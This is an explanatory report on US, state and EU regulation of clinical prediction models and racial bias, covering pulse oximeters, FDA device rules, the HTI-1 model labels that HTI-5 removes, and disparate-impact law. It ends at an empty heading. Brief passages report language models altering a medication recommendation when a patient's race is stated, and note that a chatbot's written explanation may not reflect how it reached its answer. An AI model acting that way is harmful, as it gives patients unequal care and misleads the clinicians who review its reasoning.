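The FDA explicitly classifies software that detects sepsis and raises an alarm as a device. Yet Epic's first sepsis model spread to hundreds of hospitals without clearance, so a clear classification doesn't guarantee enforcement. The classification of slower warnings is somewhat open to argument. At the town hall, the official said that an alert can qualify for exclusion if the clinician has time to consider its basis, and that not every prediction of harm within 24 hours is too urgent to qualify.

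The invented hospital's readmission model falls between two of the FDA's examples. The agency treats software that predicts hospitalization for heart failure from daily heart rate, oxygen and similar readings as a device under its oversight. It will not apply that oversight to software that estimates the risk of death 90 days and one year after a lung transplant. The hospital's model is closer to the transplant example because it uses facts already in the record, runs once when the patient goes home, and informs a phone call rather than emergency treatment.

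The nurses phone everyone above 15%, which weakens the hospital's case because it looks a lot like relying primarily on the score. The case would be stronger if the screen showed which facts raised a patient's risk and the nurses could add or remove names.

The race-based heart calculator closely resembles the FDA's own example of a tool it will not regulate, with race added as a demographic input. The FDA probably treats most such formulas the same way. But a spirometer is a device because it analyzes a signal from the patient's breath, so device law covers a race-based equation inside it. Race adjustment can do as much harm in a heart-risk calculator as in a lung test.

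A chatbot is the hardest to classify because it can do many jobs. It is a device if its maker sells it to interpret scans or manage strokes, but it may qualify for exclusion if its maker intends it to match a patient's record to published guidelines and show its sources. The official at the town hall said that software built on a large language model can meet the fourth criterion if it lets the professional review the basis for its recommendations. This is difficult because the explanation a chatbot writes may not reflect how it reached its answer.

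In August 2026 the FDA (2026) asked for comments on how to regulate devices that use generative AI. Its discussion paper proposes judging risk on two scales, one of which measures how much the software does and how independently it acts, according to Applied Clinical Trials (2026). The paper also lists uncertainty about the limits of a product's intended use as a risk, which is a problem for a rule that starts from intended use. The FDA received more than 500 comments with widely differing advice, according to RAPS's *GenAI*.

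### Models a hospital builds for itself

Whether software is a device doesn't depend on who wrote it, so an X-ray reader that a hospital builds for itself meets the definition just as a company's would. But premarket review requirements are designed for products that someone puts on the market, and the FDA generally doesn't regulate how doctors practice medicine. Under its software policy, licensed practitioners who create a tool solely for their own practice and don't promote it to others are not device manufacturers.

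This policy plainly covers one doctor's spreadsheet. It less clearly covers a large hospital system that runs its own model at 20 sites, which is harder to describe as a practitioner using a personal tool. If the hospital system sells or licenses the model to other hospitals, it is acting as a manufacturer and the ordinary rules apply.

Scott Gottlieb, a former head of the FDA, has proposed that Congress write separate rules for models that academic medical centers develop and use themselves. He argues that the law should neither treat these models as commercial devices nor leave them unregulated, according to RAPS's *Experts favor a new regulatory framework for clinical AI models*. The proposal addresses a gap, but academic centers are the hospitals best able to test their own models. Separate rules for academic centers' models would do little for a small hospital that adjusts a downloaded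 model.

Until Congress acts, the FDA is unlikely to get involved with the hypothetical hospital's readmission model, both because it is probably the kind of score the agency leaves alone and because the hospital doesn't sell it. If the model works worse for Black patients, device law probably won't correct the problem.

### The pulse oximeter

A pulse oximeter is plainly a medical device, but even one that has been through review can show a safe oxygen level when a patient with dark skin is short of oxygen. It clips to a finger and shines light through it to estimate the share of the blood's hemoglobin that carries oxygen. Skin pigment absorbs some of the light, and the estimate can be too high if the device doesn't fully allow for this.

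Researchers knew that pulse oximeters were less accurate in patients with dark skin long before regulators acted on the problem. In 1990 Amal Jubran and Martin Tobin found larger errors in Black patients on ventilators, and a laboratory study in 2005 found that dark skin affected accuracy when oxygen was low. In December 2020, during the COVID-19 pandemic, a study by Michael Sjoding and colleagues at the University of Michigan drew wide attention. They compared oximeter readings with blood samples taken at about the same time. When the oximeter read 92–96%, a range that usually reassures doctors, the blood sample showed a true oxygen level under 88% in 11.7% of the pairs from Black patients and 3.6% of those from white patients. In a second set of data from 178 hospitals, the figures were 17.0% and 6.2%.

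These errors affected treatment. In 2022 Ashraf Fawzy and colleagues studied patients with COVID-19 whose eligibility for treatment depended on their oxygen level. They found that doctors were more likely to recognize eligibility late, or miss it entirely, in Black and Hispanic patients than in white patients.

The hospital studies relied on the race in patients' records, which is a poor measure of skin color. An FDA advisory panel concluded in 2022 that other factors, such as weak blood flow to the finger, explained some of the difference. But the panel accepted that the devices performed differently on dark skin and that this put patients at greater risk.

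Makers had brought these oximeters to market through 510(k), comparing each with an earlier one. The FDA's 2013 guidance suggested testing at least ten healthy volunteers, of whom at least two, or 15% if that was more, should have dark skin. The main measure was the typical size of the error across all readings:

A = √(mean of (oximeter reading − blood sample)²)

The target for most sensors was a root-mean-square error of no more than 3 percentage points. Suppose an oximeter reads 2 points too high for eight light-skinned volunteers and 5 points too high for two dark-skinned ones. The average squared error is (8 × 4 + 2 × 25)/10 = 8.2, so the root-mean-square error is about 2.9. The device meets the target, although its error for the dark-skinned volunteers is well over 3 points.

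The FDA issued a safety warning in February 2021, held two meetings of outside advisers, and published a draft of a new testing standard on January 7, 2025. There had been evidence of the problem before the pandemic, as Al-Faruque (2025), in *Pulse Oximeters*, points out, so the draft came decades after the first warnings. Its main recommendations are:

- at least 150 healthy adults and 3,000 pairs of readings, instead of ten volunteers and 200 pairs;
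- three groups based on a ten-level scale of skin tone, with at least a quarter of the participants in each;
- instrument measurements of skin color, so that the test doesn't depend only on someone's visual judgment;
- an overall error under 3 points, with the whole margin of error below that limit;
- a difference in average error between any two skin-tone groups of less than 1.5 points when true oxygen is above 85%, and less than 3.5 points when it is between 70% and 85%.

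The oximeter in the example would now fail. With a quarter of the participants in the darkest group and the same errors, its overall error would be just over 3 points. The 3-point gap between the groups would also be twice the limit in the upper range. The separate limit on the gap matters most, because a maker could no longer use good results from light-skinned participants to offset bad results from dark-skinned participants.

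The draft also uses skin tone instead of race, which had served as a proxy for it. This makes it a better test of a light sensor than one that counted Black participants. The draft states that skin tone is not a substitute for racial and ethnic diversity, and it asks makers to report participants' race and ethnicity as well.

The FDA's draft on oximeters has weaknesses. It keeps the 3-point limit on overall error, which the advisers in 2022 wanted lowered, though makers would need stronger evidence that they meet it. Tests on healthy volunteers with good circulation may not show how a device works on very sick patients. The draft also applies only to oximeters intended for medical purposes, not those sold for sport or general wellness.

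The pulse oximeter standard is still a draft nearly two years after publication. FDA listed a pulse oximeter guidance in its *CDRH Proposed Guidances for Fiscal Year 2026*. Taylor (2026), in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*, reports that finalizing the standard is only a second-tier priority for the fiscal year that began in October 2026. A final version would still be a recommendation and would not by itself remove the older devices from hospitals. In *Pulse Oximeters*, FDA advises people at home not to rely on the device alone and to watch their symptoms.

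The delay also affects AI models that use oxygen readings, because removing the race field doesn't correct the oximeter's error.

### Updating a device without a new review

A maker normally needs a new 510(k) for a change that could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness. This discourages frequent updates, which is a problem for models that drift. Since 2022 the law has allowed a maker to submit a predetermined change control plan with its device. If the FDA authorizes the plan, the maker can carry out the changes described in it without another review.

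In the plan, the maker describes the changes it expects to make, explains how it will develop and test each one, and assesses the benefits and risks. The FDA issued its final guidance on these plans for AI devices on December 4, 2024.

For example, the maker of an AI model that reads X-rays could plan to retrain it every year on new images from the hospitals that use it. The plan might allow a release only if each racial group included enough patients to measure sensitivity and sensitivity had not fallen by more than two points in any group. A plan can therefore make a fairness audit a routine step before each release, but only if the maker includes the audit in the plan and the FDA insists on it. A maker can't use the plan to change what the device is for.

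### Why injury reports miss biased predictions

Once a device is on sale, the FDA relies heavily on reports of harm. Manufacturers must report deaths and serious injuries that their device may have caused or contributed to, as well as malfunctions that could cause such harm if they happened again. Hospitals must report deaths to the FDA and the manufacturer, and serious injuries to the manufacturer. Doctors and patients can report voluntarily.

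Adverse-event reporting works best when a device visibly malfunctions. Of the 489 events reported for the 691 AI devices, 458 were malfunctions, 30 were injuries and one was a death (Lin et al.). The reports covered only 36 of the devices. The others may be very safe, or patients may have been harmed without anyone connecting the harm to the software.

Suppose software that reads chest X-rays catches 90% of pneumonia cases in white patients and 80% in Black patients. At a hospital that sees 100 Black patients with pneumonia in a year, it misses 20, ten more than it would at the white patients' rate. None of those 20 misses looks like a malfunction, because everyone expects the software to miss some cases. A doctor may find the pneumonia the next day and have no reason to file a report.

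Even 20 injury reports would not reveal the bias, because they cover only failures and can't be used to calculate how often the software misses pneumonia. The FDA would also need to know how many Black patients with pneumonia the software had caught, and how many white patients with pneumonia it had caught and missed. Researchers exposed the oximeter's error by comparing thousands of paired readings, and individual reports could not have replaced that comparison. Makers of calculators under enforcement discretion are in practice free not to report at all.

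### Measuring performance in use

On September 30, 2025, the FDA requested public comment on how to measure the performance of AI devices in real use. It asked which measures and data sources hospitals and manufacturers rely on, how they detect drift, and what should trigger a response. The comment period closed on December 1, 2025. The request proposed no new duties, and the agency doesn't appear to have issued guidance or a rule based on the comments in the year since.

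*FDA Contracts Post-Market AI Monitoring Infrastructure* (Yesil, 2026) reports that the FDA has contracted with ECRI, a patient-safety nonprofit, to develop a system for monitoring AI devices after they go on sale. The system could supply the pooled counts that single hospitals lack. To detect racial bias, it would have to collect both successes and failures separately for each racial group, and hospitals would need a reason to send that data.

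The FDA's broader guidance on AI devices, issued in January 2025, is also still a draft. It would be the first comprehensive guidance on a device's whole life, from design to maintenance, according to OR Manager's *FDA draft guidance addresses pulse oximeter accuracy, AI devices* (2025). In it, the FDA asks makers to show that their data represent the intended patients, report performance by demographic group, and plan for monitoring. The agency also suggests a short public description of each model, which could fill many of the gaps in today's summaries.

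Taylor reports that the agency's top priorities for the fiscal year ending in September 2027 include finalizing this guidance and producing a first draft of advice on generative AI. RAPS's *This Week at FDA* reports that a senator has released draft legislation that would give the FDA new powers over AI. The final guidance would probably improve what makers of image readers submit and publish, but it would not change the position of the race-based calculators that the FDA has decided to leave alone.

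## What rules bind a prediction model that is not a medical device?

Other rules still apply to a prediction model that the FDA does not regulate. Until December 28, 2026, makers of certified health-record software must describe the predictive tools they supply with it. Civil-rights law bars hospitals from discriminating through any model they use, although in July 2026 HHS narrowed what it treats as racial discrimination. States have passed their own laws on health AI, which differ on whether they cover unintended harm.

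### The label in the record software

Certification by HHS's health-IT office, ONC, is voluntary for developers of health-record software, but hospitals need certified software for some Medicare programs. More than 96% of hospitals and 78% of office-based physicians use certified software, according to Mintz's *HHS, ONC HTI-1 Final Rule Introduces New Transparency Requirements for Artificial Intelligence* (2024). ONC finalized a rule called HTI-1 in December 2023. Since January 2025, the rule has required certified software to give its users 31 source attributes, or facts, about each predictive tool that the software's developer supplies. Many people call this set of facts a model card or a nutrition label.

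The HTI-1 rule covers tools whose models "derive relationships from training or example data" (HIMSS, *HTI-1 Final Rule Fact Sheet*, 2024). Both a simple formula fitted to patients' records and a neural network meet this definition. The rule applies whether or not the tool is a medical device, so it covers many models that the FDA does not regulate, including a readmission score sold as part of the health record software.

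Several of the attributes concern race and fairness. For each tool, the developer has to describe:

- whether race, ethnicity or certain other personal facts, such as language and date of birth, are inputs;
- which patients the training data include and exclude, how well the data represent different groups, and how relevant they are to the places that will use the tool;
- what the developer did to make the output fair and to reduce bias;
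- how valid and fair the tool was in tests, both on data from the same source as the training data and on data from elsewhere, and who ran the outside tests;
- how often someone monitors its validity and fairness, how it performs on local data, and how often the developer updates or corrects it.

The remaining attributes include who built the tool, who paid for it, its purpose and its known risks. Alerts that follow published guidelines instead of a fitted model have a shorter list, which also includes the use of race.

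HTI-1 requires disclosure but sets no standard of performance. A vendor could report that its model catches 80% of returning white patients and 60% of returning Black patients and still keep its certificate. The vendor can also state that it has no information for some attributes, including outside tests and fairness in local data. None of the 31 attributes covers how hospitals recorded the race of the patients in the training data. A model that a hospital builds itself or buys from a separate company needs no disclosure unless the record vendor supplies the model, though the vendor's software must let the hospital enter the same information.

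The rule also requires developers to manage risk. They must analyze the possible harm from each predictive tool they supply under eight headings: validity, reliability, robustness, fairness, intelligibility, safety, security and privacy. They must also act to reduce the risks, set policies for how they acquire and use data, and publish a summary of these practices. This part of HTI-1 is the closest to ordinary product regulation because it requires developers to look for problems as well as report what they know.

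Suppose the hypothetical hospital is choosing a readmission model from its health-record vendor. The label might show that race is an input, that 4% of the training patients were Black and that nobody has tested the model's fairness on outside data. The hospital would then know to test the model on its own Black patients before using it.

### Why the government is removing the label

ONC finalized the HTI-5 rule on October 26, 2026. It drops 14 of the 60 certification requirements and revises seven others, as Vaidya (2026) reports in *ONC cuts health IT certification criteria in HTI-5 final rule*. One revision removes both the source attributes and the risk-management duty, effective December 28. ONC had originally proposed dropping 34 requirements, so it gave up many of its planned cuts but kept this one.

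The headline figure of $1.55 billion makes the savings look larger than they are. Pennic (2026), in *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance*, explains that it is the present value of saving about $108 million a year forever. The figure also covers the whole rule, most of which has nothing to do with AI.

ONC gave its main reasons in its proposed rule of December 2025 (ASTP/ONC, 2025). Developers had told the agency that most clinicians lacked the time or technical background to use the attributes during care. It knew of no public evidence that any doctor, nurse or administrator had opened any of them. In 2023 it had predicted that better information would lead hospitals to choose better sepsis models, saving up to $3 billion over ten years, but it had seen no sign of this.

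This is weak evidence that the label failed. The software had been in use for less than a year, and nobody had to publish figures on who opened the attributes. Hospitals also rarely replace a model within months of reading about its flaws. But ONC was right that no results supported its $3 billion estimate, and defenders of the label could cite few results themselves.

The complaint about unequal treatment is stronger. A record vendor has to label its readmission score, while a company that sells a similar score separately does not. The EHR Association, which represents record vendors, called this "simply unacceptable" in a letter that ONC quoted. ONC said its limited authority prevented it from treating similar technologies alike, so it couldn't extend the rule to everyone. When ONC released the final rule, the EHR Association (2026) said it was pleased that the office had adopted a number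 of its recommendations.

Politics also contributed to the HTI-5 proposal. HTI-1 had cited two of President Biden's executive orders, one on racial equity and one on AI. President Trump revoked both on his first day back in office, then ordered agencies to review actions taken under the AI order. In a letter opposing the proposal, the California Department of Justice (2026) argued that an executive order does not excuse an agency from justifying a change in its rules. Any state or group challenging HTI-5 in court could make the same argument.

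### Who was meant to read it

Most public comments on HTI-5 opposed removing the label, according to Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026), a doctor's blog post on the final rule. Some pointed out that its real readers were the hospital teams that govern, buy and check the safety of software. On this view, it doesn't matter that a nurse never opens the label.

California's inquiry into hospital algorithms supports this objection. It found that hospitals relied on vendors' assurances, and that some had removed race from their data but reported no check on whether bias remained. The state's letter also cites a survey by the Coalition for Health AI in which about 90% of some 150 respondents rated transparency as important. This is weak evidence of demand, because the respondents were the coalition's own members and could call transparency important without committing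 to anything. The coalition's report that 36 health systems had adopted its voluntary model card is better evidence, and suggests that some labels will survive without a federal requirement.

ONC acknowledged the value of transparency but went ahead. Nonalgorithmic reports that ONC replied that compliance costs discouraged investment and that algorithm safety was a matter for the FDA and the federal nondiscrimination rule. ONC's *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2026) adds that lower barriers to certification will attract more competitors and give hospitals more choice.

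Neither argument answers the objection well. The FDA has decided not to regulate many of these models, and more choice helps a hospital only if it can tell the products apart. The nondiscrimination rule requires hospitals to make reasonable efforts to find out which of their tools use race, and for many tools the label was the easiest way to do so. From late December, hospitals that want this information will have to get it through their contracts.

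### What hospitals owe patients under Section 1557

Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act bans discrimination by race, color, national origin, sex, age or disability in health programs that receive federal money. HHS's current rule implementing it, *Nondiscrimination in Health Programs and Activities* (2024), binds nearly all hospitals, many health insurers, the insurance marketplaces and HHS's own programs. It also binds most doctors, because HHS now counts payments from Medicare Part B, which covers doctors' services, as federal assistance. The rule does not bind a software vendor unless the vendor itself receives federal money.

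One section of the rule, 45 CFR 92.210, is about "patient care decision support tools". The term covers any tool, automated or not, that supports clinical decisions, from paper flowcharts to neural networks. It includes tools for allocating care, such as a model used to choose which patients get a phone call, but not software used only for billing or ordering supplies.

Paragraph (a) of the section forbids discrimination through the use of these tools and has applied since July 2024. Paragraph (b) requires continuing, reasonable efforts to identify tools with inputs that measure race or another protected trait. Paragraph (c) requires reasonable efforts to reduce the risk of discrimination from each tool identified. Hospitals had until May 1, 2025 to comply with (b) and (c).

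"Reasonable efforts" depends on the circumstances. In its explanation of the rule, HHS lists four considerations:

- the size and resources of the organization, so that a large hospital has to do more than a small practice;
- whether it used the tool as the developer intended or customized it;
- whether the developer supplied information about possible discrimination;
- whether it has a process for evaluating tools, such as questioning developers, reading journals or reviewing patients' complaints.

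Under the third consideration, losing the label may weaken the hospital's duty as well as leave it less informed. A hospital that received a label listing race as an input could hardly claim ignorance. Once vendors stop sending labels, a hospital that never asked for one will find it easier to argue that it made a reasonable effort and found nothing.

A large hospital would probably start by listing its tools and their inputs, a list few hospitals had before, and then decide what to do about each race-based tool. Paragraph (c) does not require the hospital to remove race, so it could switch to a race-free formula, limit the tool to decisions where the adjustment has support, or keep the tool and have doctors review the results. A hospital that still used the old kidney equation today would struggle to defend it, because the specialists' own task force replaced it in 2021. The hospital would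 have a better case for a race-based cancer model if it could show that the race term found more patients who needed screening.

Chatbots are harder to fit into this scheme because they have no race field, but a doctor's note may mention the patient's race. California's letter describes a Cedars-Sinai study in which two language models left out medication for a patient with attention-deficit/hyperactivity disorder when the case stated the patient's race, but suggested it when the case didn't. It is debatable whether such a model "employs" an input that measures race. A cautious hospital would assume that it does, since mentioning race in the text can change the treatment the model recommends.

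### Enforcement so far

HHS's Office for Civil Rights (OCR) can investigate a complaint or open a case itself. It usually seeks a voluntary agreement, but HHS can cut off federal funds or refer a case to the Justice Department. As of early December 2026, OCR does not appear to have announced any penalty or settlement under 92.210.

OCR set a precedent in 2020, before the section existed, when it got Alabama, Pennsylvania, Tennessee and Utah to change their plans for rationing ventilators and other scarce care during the COVID-19 pandemic, after complaints that the plans discriminated by disability or age. Advocates could complain because the criteria were in public documents, but a patient who never gets a call from a nurse has no way of knowing that a model ranked her too low.

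Patients can also sue under Section 1557. But the Supreme Court ruled in 2022 that they can't recover damages for emotional distress under this kind of law, so they have little to claim if a biased score caused worry or delay but no provable injury. The kidney cases are unusual because a patient can point to a formula, a laboratory result and a date on the transplant list.

### What the 2025 court ruling left in place

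In October 2025, a federal court in Mississippi struck down parts of the 2024 rule in *Tennessee v. Kennedy*, but only to the extent that they extended the ban on sex discrimination to gender identity. Some readers mistakenly took the decision to mean that the whole rule was gone.

A June 2026 notice in the Federal Register lists every provision the court struck down, and section 92.210 is not among them. According to the notice, the rest of the rule remains in force. A hospital therefore still has all three duties, though HHS could amend or repeal the section through a new rule.

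### The end of disparate-impact liability

The larger change for race came in July 2026 and concerned Title VI of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, a different law, which bans discrimination by race, color or national origin in programs that receive federal money. For decades, HHS's regulations under Title VI also banned practices with a discriminatory effect, even an unintended one. Lawyers call this disparate impact, and they call treating people differently because of their race disparate treatment.

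A disparate-impact case had three steps. HHS first had to show that a neutral practice harmed one racial group disproportionately. The hospital could then defend the practice by showing a substantial, legitimate reason for it. If the hospital did, HHS could still win by showing that another practice would serve the same purpose with less harm.

The cost-predicting tool that Obermeyer's team studied would have been a good test. A hospital could have argued that it needed some way to choose patients for a program with few places. HHS could then have cited the team's alternative model, which was trained to predict illness instead of cost, and demanded that the hospital switch to it. HHS would not have had to prove that anyone meant to disadvantage Black patients.

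On July 23, 2026, HHS announced that it had removed these provisions, effective immediately. It argued that Title VI prohibits only intentional discrimination, so the regulations went further than the statute. It also argued that fear of liability pushed hospitals into racial balancing. OCR's director said the department would no longer press doctors and hospitals "to sort people by race to satisfy a statistic". The change followed an April 2025 executive order and a similar rule from the Justice Department.

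The legal argument has some support in *Alexander v. Sandoval* (2001), where the Supreme Court accepted that Title VI bans only intentional discrimination. But the Court assumed, without deciding, that agencies could still write regulations against unjustified effects, and a majority of the justices had accepted such regulations in a 1983 case. So precedent allowed HHS to drop the provisions but did not clearly require it to.

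HHS's worry about racial balancing also has some basis for clinical models. A hospital anxious about its statistics might adjust a model until it selected equal shares of each group, even if one group was sicker. However, the old law did not require equal shares. The test was whether the hospital could justify a difference and whether a less harmful alternative existed.

Critics of the new rule object that a test of intent suits clinical algorithms poorly, because a model can cause a large, avoidable disparity that nobody chose. The developer of the cost-predicting tool probably never considered that cost would understate Black patients' needs, and the hospitals that bought it couldn't see how it worked. The critics also point out that *Sandoval* barred private individuals from suing over disparate impact under the Title VI regulations, which left enforcement to the government, and the government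 has now given it up.

It is unclear how much enforcement patients have lost in practice. OCR does not appear to have won a disparate-impact case against a clinical prediction model while it could still bring one. But the possibility of such a case gave hospitals a reason to audit race-blind models and fix any problems they found.

### Two models under the new rules

The table compares two faulty models that the invented hospital could have. The race-based version adds 0.5 to the sum for every Black patient. The race-blind version flags 80% of the white patients who return and 60% of the Black patients who return.

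| | Race-based model | Race-blind model |
|---|---|---|
| Must the hospital try to identify it under 92.210(b)? | Yes | Only if it uses another protected trait, such as age |
| Must the hospital try to reduce the risk under 92.210(c)? | Yes | Only if (b) covers it |
| What kind of discrimination might it involve? | Disparate treatment | Disparate impact, unless someone intended the gap |
| Could HHS act under Title VI before July 2026? | Yes | Yes, if the gap was unjustified or avoidable |
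| Can HHS act under Title VI now? | Yes | Only with evidence of intent |

The race-based model treats two patients with the same results differently because one is recorded as Black. That can be disparate treatment even if the developer meant well, so the July rule does not protect it. Courts usually allow a racial classification only if it serves a compelling purpose and is narrowly tailored to that purpose. The Supreme Court applied this test to a private university through Title VI in the 2023 Harvard admissions case. There is little case law on clinical formulas, but a hospital would probably have to show that the race term improves care and that no race-blind model works as well.

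This test applies whichever group benefits. It threatens the old kidney multiplier, which delayed Black patients' care, but it could also threaten a cancer model that uses race to get more Black patients screened. The administration opposes sorting people by race, which gives some support to reformers who want race out of clinical formulas for different reasons.

The race-blind model is legally safer for the hospital, even though it may do more harm. The Supreme Court's test of intent requires that a decision-maker acted "because of" a harmful effect on a group, not merely "in spite of" it. A hospital would clearly have discriminatory intent if it chose the model so that nurses would make fewer calls to Black patients, but it might not if it chose the model because it was cheap, knowing that Black patients would get fewer calls.

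HHS says it will still consider statistical disparities, along with other evidence, when it looks for intent. The other evidence might include emails, a departure from the hospital's usual approval process, or a decision to ignore a better model. If the hospital measures the 20-point gap and does nothing, its audit report could help to prove a case against it, whereas not measuring the gap would leave less evidence to find. A hospital's lawyers might therefore advise against the audits that its Black patients most need.

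### Does the change reach Section 1557?

HHS's announcement concerns Title VI and does not mention Section 1557, but Section 1557 takes its ban on racial discrimination and its means of enforcement from Title VI. The 2024 rule also requires recipients to obey the specific prohibitions in HHS's Title VI regulations. By deleting the ban on discriminatory effects from those regulations, HHS probably also removed it from racial discrimination cases under Section 1557.

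Paragraphs (b) and (c) of 92.210 are less exposed, because a hospital's duty to look for tools that use race depends on the tools' inputs, regardless of intent or effect.

The rules may even cover some race-blind models. Most clinical models use age or sex, and paragraph (b) covers those traits too. Paragraph (c) requires the hospital to reduce the risk of "discrimination" from the tool, and does not limit that duty to the trait that brought the tool under the rule. Read literally, a hospital whose readmission model uses age must also try to reduce the risk of racial discrimination from it. But HHS could argue that discrimination now means intentional discrimination, in which case the duty would require little. No court appears to have settled the question.

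Hospitals can't safely rely on HHS's present reading, because a later administration could restore the old one and patients may challenge decisions hospitals make now years later.

### What a hospital can do to repair the harm

Suppose the hospital finds that its race-blind model misses too many Black patients. The law makes some repairs much safer than others.

It can retrain the model for everyone, for example by counting returns to other hospitals as well as its own. It can also lower the cutoff from 15% to 12% for all patients. Both changes may help Black patients most, but neither uses a patient's race to decide who gets a call. A federal appeals court accepted a similar approach in 2023, when it upheld a Virginia high school's race-neutral admissions policy against a claim that the school board had meant to change the racial mix.

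A lower cutoff for Black patients alone would be much riskier legally. If a Black patient and a white patient both had an estimated risk of 13%, the hospital would call only the Black patient. The hospital could argue that the Black patient's true risk is higher because the model underestimates it. A court would then ask why the hospital hadn't corrected the model instead.

Nothing in HHS's announcement forbids a hospital from auditing its model by race, and counting the missed patients in each racial group doesn't change anyone's care. The hospital can also search for people the old model missed, provided it rescores every past patient and contacts everyone who should have been called.

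The waiting-time credits for Black kidney patients are harder to defend. But in the Harvard case the Supreme Court recognized that race-based action may be lawful when it remedies specific, identified discrimination that broke the law. The credits come closer to this than most racial preferences, because each candidate needs a laboratory result showing that the race term delayed them. The difficult question would be whether the old equations were unlawful or only mistaken. A ruling in one of the pending kidney suits that they were unlawful would help the network defend the credits.

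### States that count unintended harm, and states that don't

Some state laws still apply to the race-blind model. In December 2025, New Jersey's civil-rights agency finalized rules under the state's discrimination law that ban unjustified disparate impact, including from automated decision tools. The rules cover places open to the public as well as employers and landlords. California bars discrimination in state-funded programs, and its regulations cover practices with a discriminatory effect.

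A January 2025 advisory from California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, also gives examples of health AI uses that he thinks could break existing state law. One is a model that uses past insurance claims to decide who gets care and denies services to groups that have had poor access to care. This example closely matches the cost-predicting tool. Another is double-booking a patient's appointment because software predicts that this "type of person" will not turn up. The California Department of Justice notes that the University of California San Francisco reported bias in such a model, which led to more double-booking of marginalized patients. The advisory is the attorney general's opinion, and a court might disagree, but hospitals can see from it where he may act.

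Texas took the opposite approach. Its general AI law, in force since January 2026, bans developing or using AI systems with the intent to discriminate unlawfully, and provides that disparate impact alone does not prove that intent. It also requires health-care providers to tell patients when they use AI in their care. A patient in Houston may therefore learn that a model helped decide her treatment but have no claim under that law if the model works worse for Black patients. In Newark, a patient who might have such a claim may never learn that a model was used.

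Many of the newer state laws concern narrower problems. California requires clinics to tell patients when generative AI wrote a message about their care, unless a clinician reviewed it. California, Arizona, Maryland and Nebraska restrict health insurers' use of AI to refuse care, mostly by requiring a human decision or review.

Early figures from a Medicare pilot, which uses AI to help decide in advance whether to pay for certain treatments, suggest why human review matters. Nonalgorithmic reports that the AI approved 62% of requests in Texas and that the approval rate rose to 84% after human review. Reviewers therefore reversed more than half of the decisions in which the AI withheld approval. But reviewing refusals does not help a patient whom a hospital's model never flags, because there is no refusal to review.

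### Can Washington override the states?

Federal law already limits some of these state rules. Many employers pay their workers' medical claims themselves instead of buying insurance, and a 1974 law on employee benefits largely shields those plans from state insurance law. State limits on AI refusals therefore do not cover a large share of workers. HTI-5, by contrast, removes a condition of federal certification and does not by itself stop a state from requiring vendors to provide the same facts.

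The Trump administration wants broader limits on state AI laws. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99–1 to drop a proposed ten-year freeze on such laws from a budget bill. That December the president signed an order directing the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge them in court. In the order, he singled out Colorado's 2024 law against algorithmic discrimination, which state legislators had already delayed until June 2026.

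An executive order can't cancel a state law by itself. That takes an act of Congress, a federal regulation authorized by Congress, or a court ruling. Congress does not appear to have passed a general ban on state AI laws by early December 2026. The order may still discourage states from passing new laws, because it also threatens to withhold some federal funds. General civil-rights and consumer laws like those California relies on are harder to attack, because they apply to any business practice, not only the use of AI.

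### What attorneys general have done

State attorneys general have so far investigated racial bias in clinical models more often than they have sued over it. California has published its findings on hospitals, the legal advisory and the letter against HTI-5, but has apparently not brought a public case against a hospital or vendor. The nearest example of enforcement comes from lending. In July 2025 Massachusetts reached a $2.5 million settlement with Earnest, a student-loan company that denied wrongdoing, over claims that its automated model disadvantaged Black and Hispanic applicants. The state used consumer-protection and fair-lending laws, and did not need to show that Earnest had intended the disparity.

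Texas has used consumer law against a health AI company, though the case did not concern race. Pieces Technologies sold software that summarized patients' records, and at least four major Texas hospitals used it. The company advertised a "severe hallucination rate" of less than one in 100,000. The attorney general alleged that this rate was probably inaccurate and misleading. In a September 2024 settlement, Pieces denied wrongdoing and paid no fine, but agreed to explain how it calculates any accuracy figures it advertises.

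The same approach could work against a vendor that falsely claims its model is equally accurate for every racial group. It reaches vendors directly, which Section 1557 usually doesn't, but it requires the vendor to have made a specific claim. HTI-1 required vendors to disclose details about fairness that an investigator could check. After December 28, a vendor can avoid the risk of such a case by publishing none.

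## How do the European Union and the United Kingdom regulate the same models?

A readmission score that a US vendor sells in Europe may count as a medical device there, because EU and UK device law have no equivalent of the American exclusion for software whose reasoning a doctor can review. But both regimes are less strict in practice than their rules suggest. The EU has postponed its main duties on bias in medical AI until August 2028, and the UK lets the makers of many AI tools certify their own products.

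### How EU device law classifies software

Under the EU's Medical Device Regulation, which has applied since May 2021, software is a medical device if its maker intends it for the diagnosis, prevention, monitoring, prediction, prognosis or treatment of disease. Software that only stores, sends or searches records is not. In 2017 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that a program that checks a patient's data for dangerous drug combinations and doses is a device, even though it doesn't act on the patient's body.

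The regulation sorts software by the harm a wrong decision could do. Software that informs a decision about diagnosis or treatment is in class IIa by default. It moves up to class IIb if the decision could cause a serious decline in health or lead to surgery, and to class III if it could cause death or irreversible decline. Most other software is in class I, where the maker itself declares that the product meets the rules. Before sale, a device in class IIa or higher needs a certificate from a notified body, an organization that a national government designates to assess products.

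A race-based heart-risk calculator that the FDA leaves alone would probably need a certificate in the EU if a company sold it as software, because doctors use it to decide who gets statins. The certificate would not guarantee that the calculator works equally well for every racial group, since the regulation requires clinical evidence but does not require makers to report results by race.

Many older programs have also never had an outside review. Their makers put them in class I under the rules that applied before 2021. These companies can keep selling the programs until the end of 2028 if they applied to a notified body by May 2024 and don't change the programs significantly.

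### What the AI Act adds

The EU's AI Act of 2024 places extra duties on "high-risk" systems. AI software that is a medical device is high-risk if device law requires an outside body to assess it, which generally means class IIa and above. Some other health uses are high-risk regardless of device law, including emergency triage and public authorities' decisions about who is eligible for health care. A simple published formula, such as the kidney equation, may not count as AI.

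For a high-risk system, the main duties are:

- data governance: the developer must document where the data came from and why someone first collected them, check them for bias, and use data that are "sufficiently representative" of the people the system is for;
- logging: the system must record events automatically, and the developer and the hospital must keep the logs for at least six months;
- human oversight: staff must be able to understand the system's limits, override it and stop it, and must know about automation bias;
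- postmarket monitoring: the developer must collect and analyze evidence of performance for as long as the system is in use, and report serious incidents.

The data duty does the most for racial fairness, but representative data can still include too few patients from a minority group. Suppose 4% of a hospital's patients are Black, and a developer trains a readmission model on a representative sample of 2,000 patient records. The sample includes 80 Black patients. If one in ten of them is readmitted, the model has only eight readmitted Black patients to learn from.

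### What applies at the end of 2026

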